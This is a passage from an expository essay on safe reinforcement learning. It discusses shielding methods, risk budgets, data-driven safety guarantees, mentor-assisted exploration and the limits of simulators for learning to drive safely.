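An agent can also learn its own danger estimate and backup policy. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget that it uses up as it acts. A network learns to estimate the lowest future risk still achievable after each action, and a backup policy learns to achieve it. When the agent's plans would exceed its remaining budget, a shield mixes in the backup action often enough to bring the expected risk back down.

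This needs no model and no initial safe policy, but the guarantee depends on the estimate. If the budget is x and the estimate is wrong by at most Δ anywhere, the expected cost can reach

x + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the extra term is 2. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1, the agent could cause two more per episode than planned. The bound is therefore useless for catastrophes unless the estimate is extremely accurate, which it usually isn't at the start of training. In practice, ProSh did much better than the bound suggests. It stayed within the limit from the start on two of six benchmark tasks, and after a short initial period on two more. On the last two, it kept close to the limit but did not reliably stay below it, while most rival methods clearly exceeded theirs.

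### Shields built from data

Engineers can also use data to build the model that a shield requires. The simplest way is to count how often each action led to each result and treat these frequencies as the true probabilities. If an agent has taken an action 100 times without a crash, the shield treats the action as perfectly safe. By the 3/n rule, the true risk could still be 3%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability and bases its shield on the worst values in each range. With 95% confidence, the true probabilities all lie within their ranges. If they do, the agent meets its safety requirement both during and after training. In the experiments, shields built on simple frequencies often fell short of the required safety level when data was scarce, while the robust shields met it. Each safety measurement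 used only 15 episodes, so the proof supports the guarantee much more strongly than these tests do.

The robust shields were overcautious when they had little data, and in one version of Pac-Man the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more data, the shields became almost as good as one with perfect knowledge, but this took up to 20,000 samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The samples came from a simulator. To collect them on a real road, an agent would have to repeat dangerous actions, such as swerving into oncoming traffic, just as many times.

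No amount of data can rule out a result that has never occurred. The researchers therefore had to assume either that they knew which results were possible or that every possible result had a known minimum probability.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid collecting data separately. Their agent is given the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. It learns the probabilities as it explores, and the shield is recalculated every 1,000 episodes. In most of their five simulated environments, this shield allowed about as many violations as one calculated from the true probabilities. The final policies were unsafe in 0% to 8.3% of episodes, depending on the environment.

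In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one where the danger came later. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, it kept the agent on the safe road and no episodes ended badly. A human supervisor who looks only a few seconds ahead would presumably also let the agent take the dangerous road.

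This agent has little protection at the beginning. With no data, the shield cannot rate any action as safe enough, so it allows any action that looks about as safe as the best option, which presumably blocks very little. Later, the shield blocks actions known to be risky, but also actions with too little data to judge, and the agent can't collect more data on an action while it is blocked. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a completely random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it. When they restricted these random steps to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two environments. In a car that makes ten decisions per second, a 5% rate would mean one unchecked random action every two seconds on average.

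### The price of trying everything

The trade-off that Brorholt and colleagues found extends beyond their method. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) proved that an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1, if its performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. The proof assumes, roughly, that the true environment gives the agent no way to get near-perfect reward forever.

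Whatever an agent has observed, it can't rule out that pressing a button it has never pressed would now lead to far more reward. An agent that is sure to do well even in an environment where this is true must eventually press the button, unless it loses the ability to. If the button is deadly, the agent can't recover from pressing it.

The proof is sound, but it concerns an extremely ambitious goal, like building a car that would learn to drive optimally under every conceivable set of physical laws. A car that drives about as well as a careful person would be enough. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent with that more modest aim. It explores by letting a mentor choose the action, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more from doing so.

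Plaut, Zhu and Russell have a similar aim in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids a catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be what the mentor would do there. Their assumption that lessons carry over between similar situations is then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation x′, the added risk is at most proportional to how different the two situations are. This is much the same smoothness assumption as in SafeOpt, and it fails in the same cases, when situations that look similar carry very different risks. For example, an icy road can look almost identical to a wet one but be much more dangerous.

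The mentor's behaviour must also follow a learnable pattern, meaning one that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. An agent that can ask for help can therefore learn any such pattern even when mistakes can be catastrophic. This is probably the most encouraging theoretical result on the subject.

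Even if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor a question approaches zero, the total number of questions can still be large. If that number grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, an agent would ask 1,000 questions in a million steps and 10,000 in 100 million. The agent also does no better than its mentor, so if the mentor overlooks a danger, the agent will too.

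The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, so time is again a problem. An attentive supervisor needs 1.8 seconds to respond, and a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. The agent would have to notice that it needs help at least 25 metres before an accident becomes unavoidable, or have something safe to do while it waits. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method of safe exploration for a similar reason: it assumes an emergency stop that in effect stops time in any state. A cautious policy that slows the car down could keep it safe during the wait on an empty road, but not in the path of an ambulance.

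### Where the first knowledge comes from

In practice, most of the knowledge that makes an agent's first steps safe comes from simulators and recordings of people. A simulator solves the problem that made the Blocker take so much human time, because an agent can crash in it a million times and every crash is a useful example. It can also supply the cautious policy, as it did for the race car.

What an agent learns in the simulator depends on what engineers train it to do. Tomilin and colleagues first trained agents to ignore cost, then switched to constrained methods. On a robot arm task, all but one of these methods still exceeded the cost limit after the switch. An agent meant to keep learning in the real world should therefore be cautious before it leaves the simulator. Even that may not be enough. In the SOOPER experiments, all the methods started from the same cautious policies, but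 only SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task.

The guarantee for a policy trained in a simulator also requires a bound on the simulator's error. For a race car, engineers can measure tyre grip and steering delay and add a margin. They have no comparable way to bound the error in simulating a child who runs after a ball. A simulator contains only the dangers its builders thought of. If Uber had built a simulator that assumed, as its software did, that people cross only at crosswalks, its cars would have learned nothing about jaywalkers from it.

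Recordings of human drivers don't have this gap, because they contain whatever happened on the road. Wendl and colleagues trained one of their cautious policies on 2 million recorded steps of a simulated task, without any practice of its own. At ten steps per second, that would be about 56 hours of driving, which is easy to collect. But recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of recovering from dangerous situations, which is also a problem in behavioural cloning. Staying close to the recordings keeps a policy fairly safe, although it has to depart from them to learn anything new.
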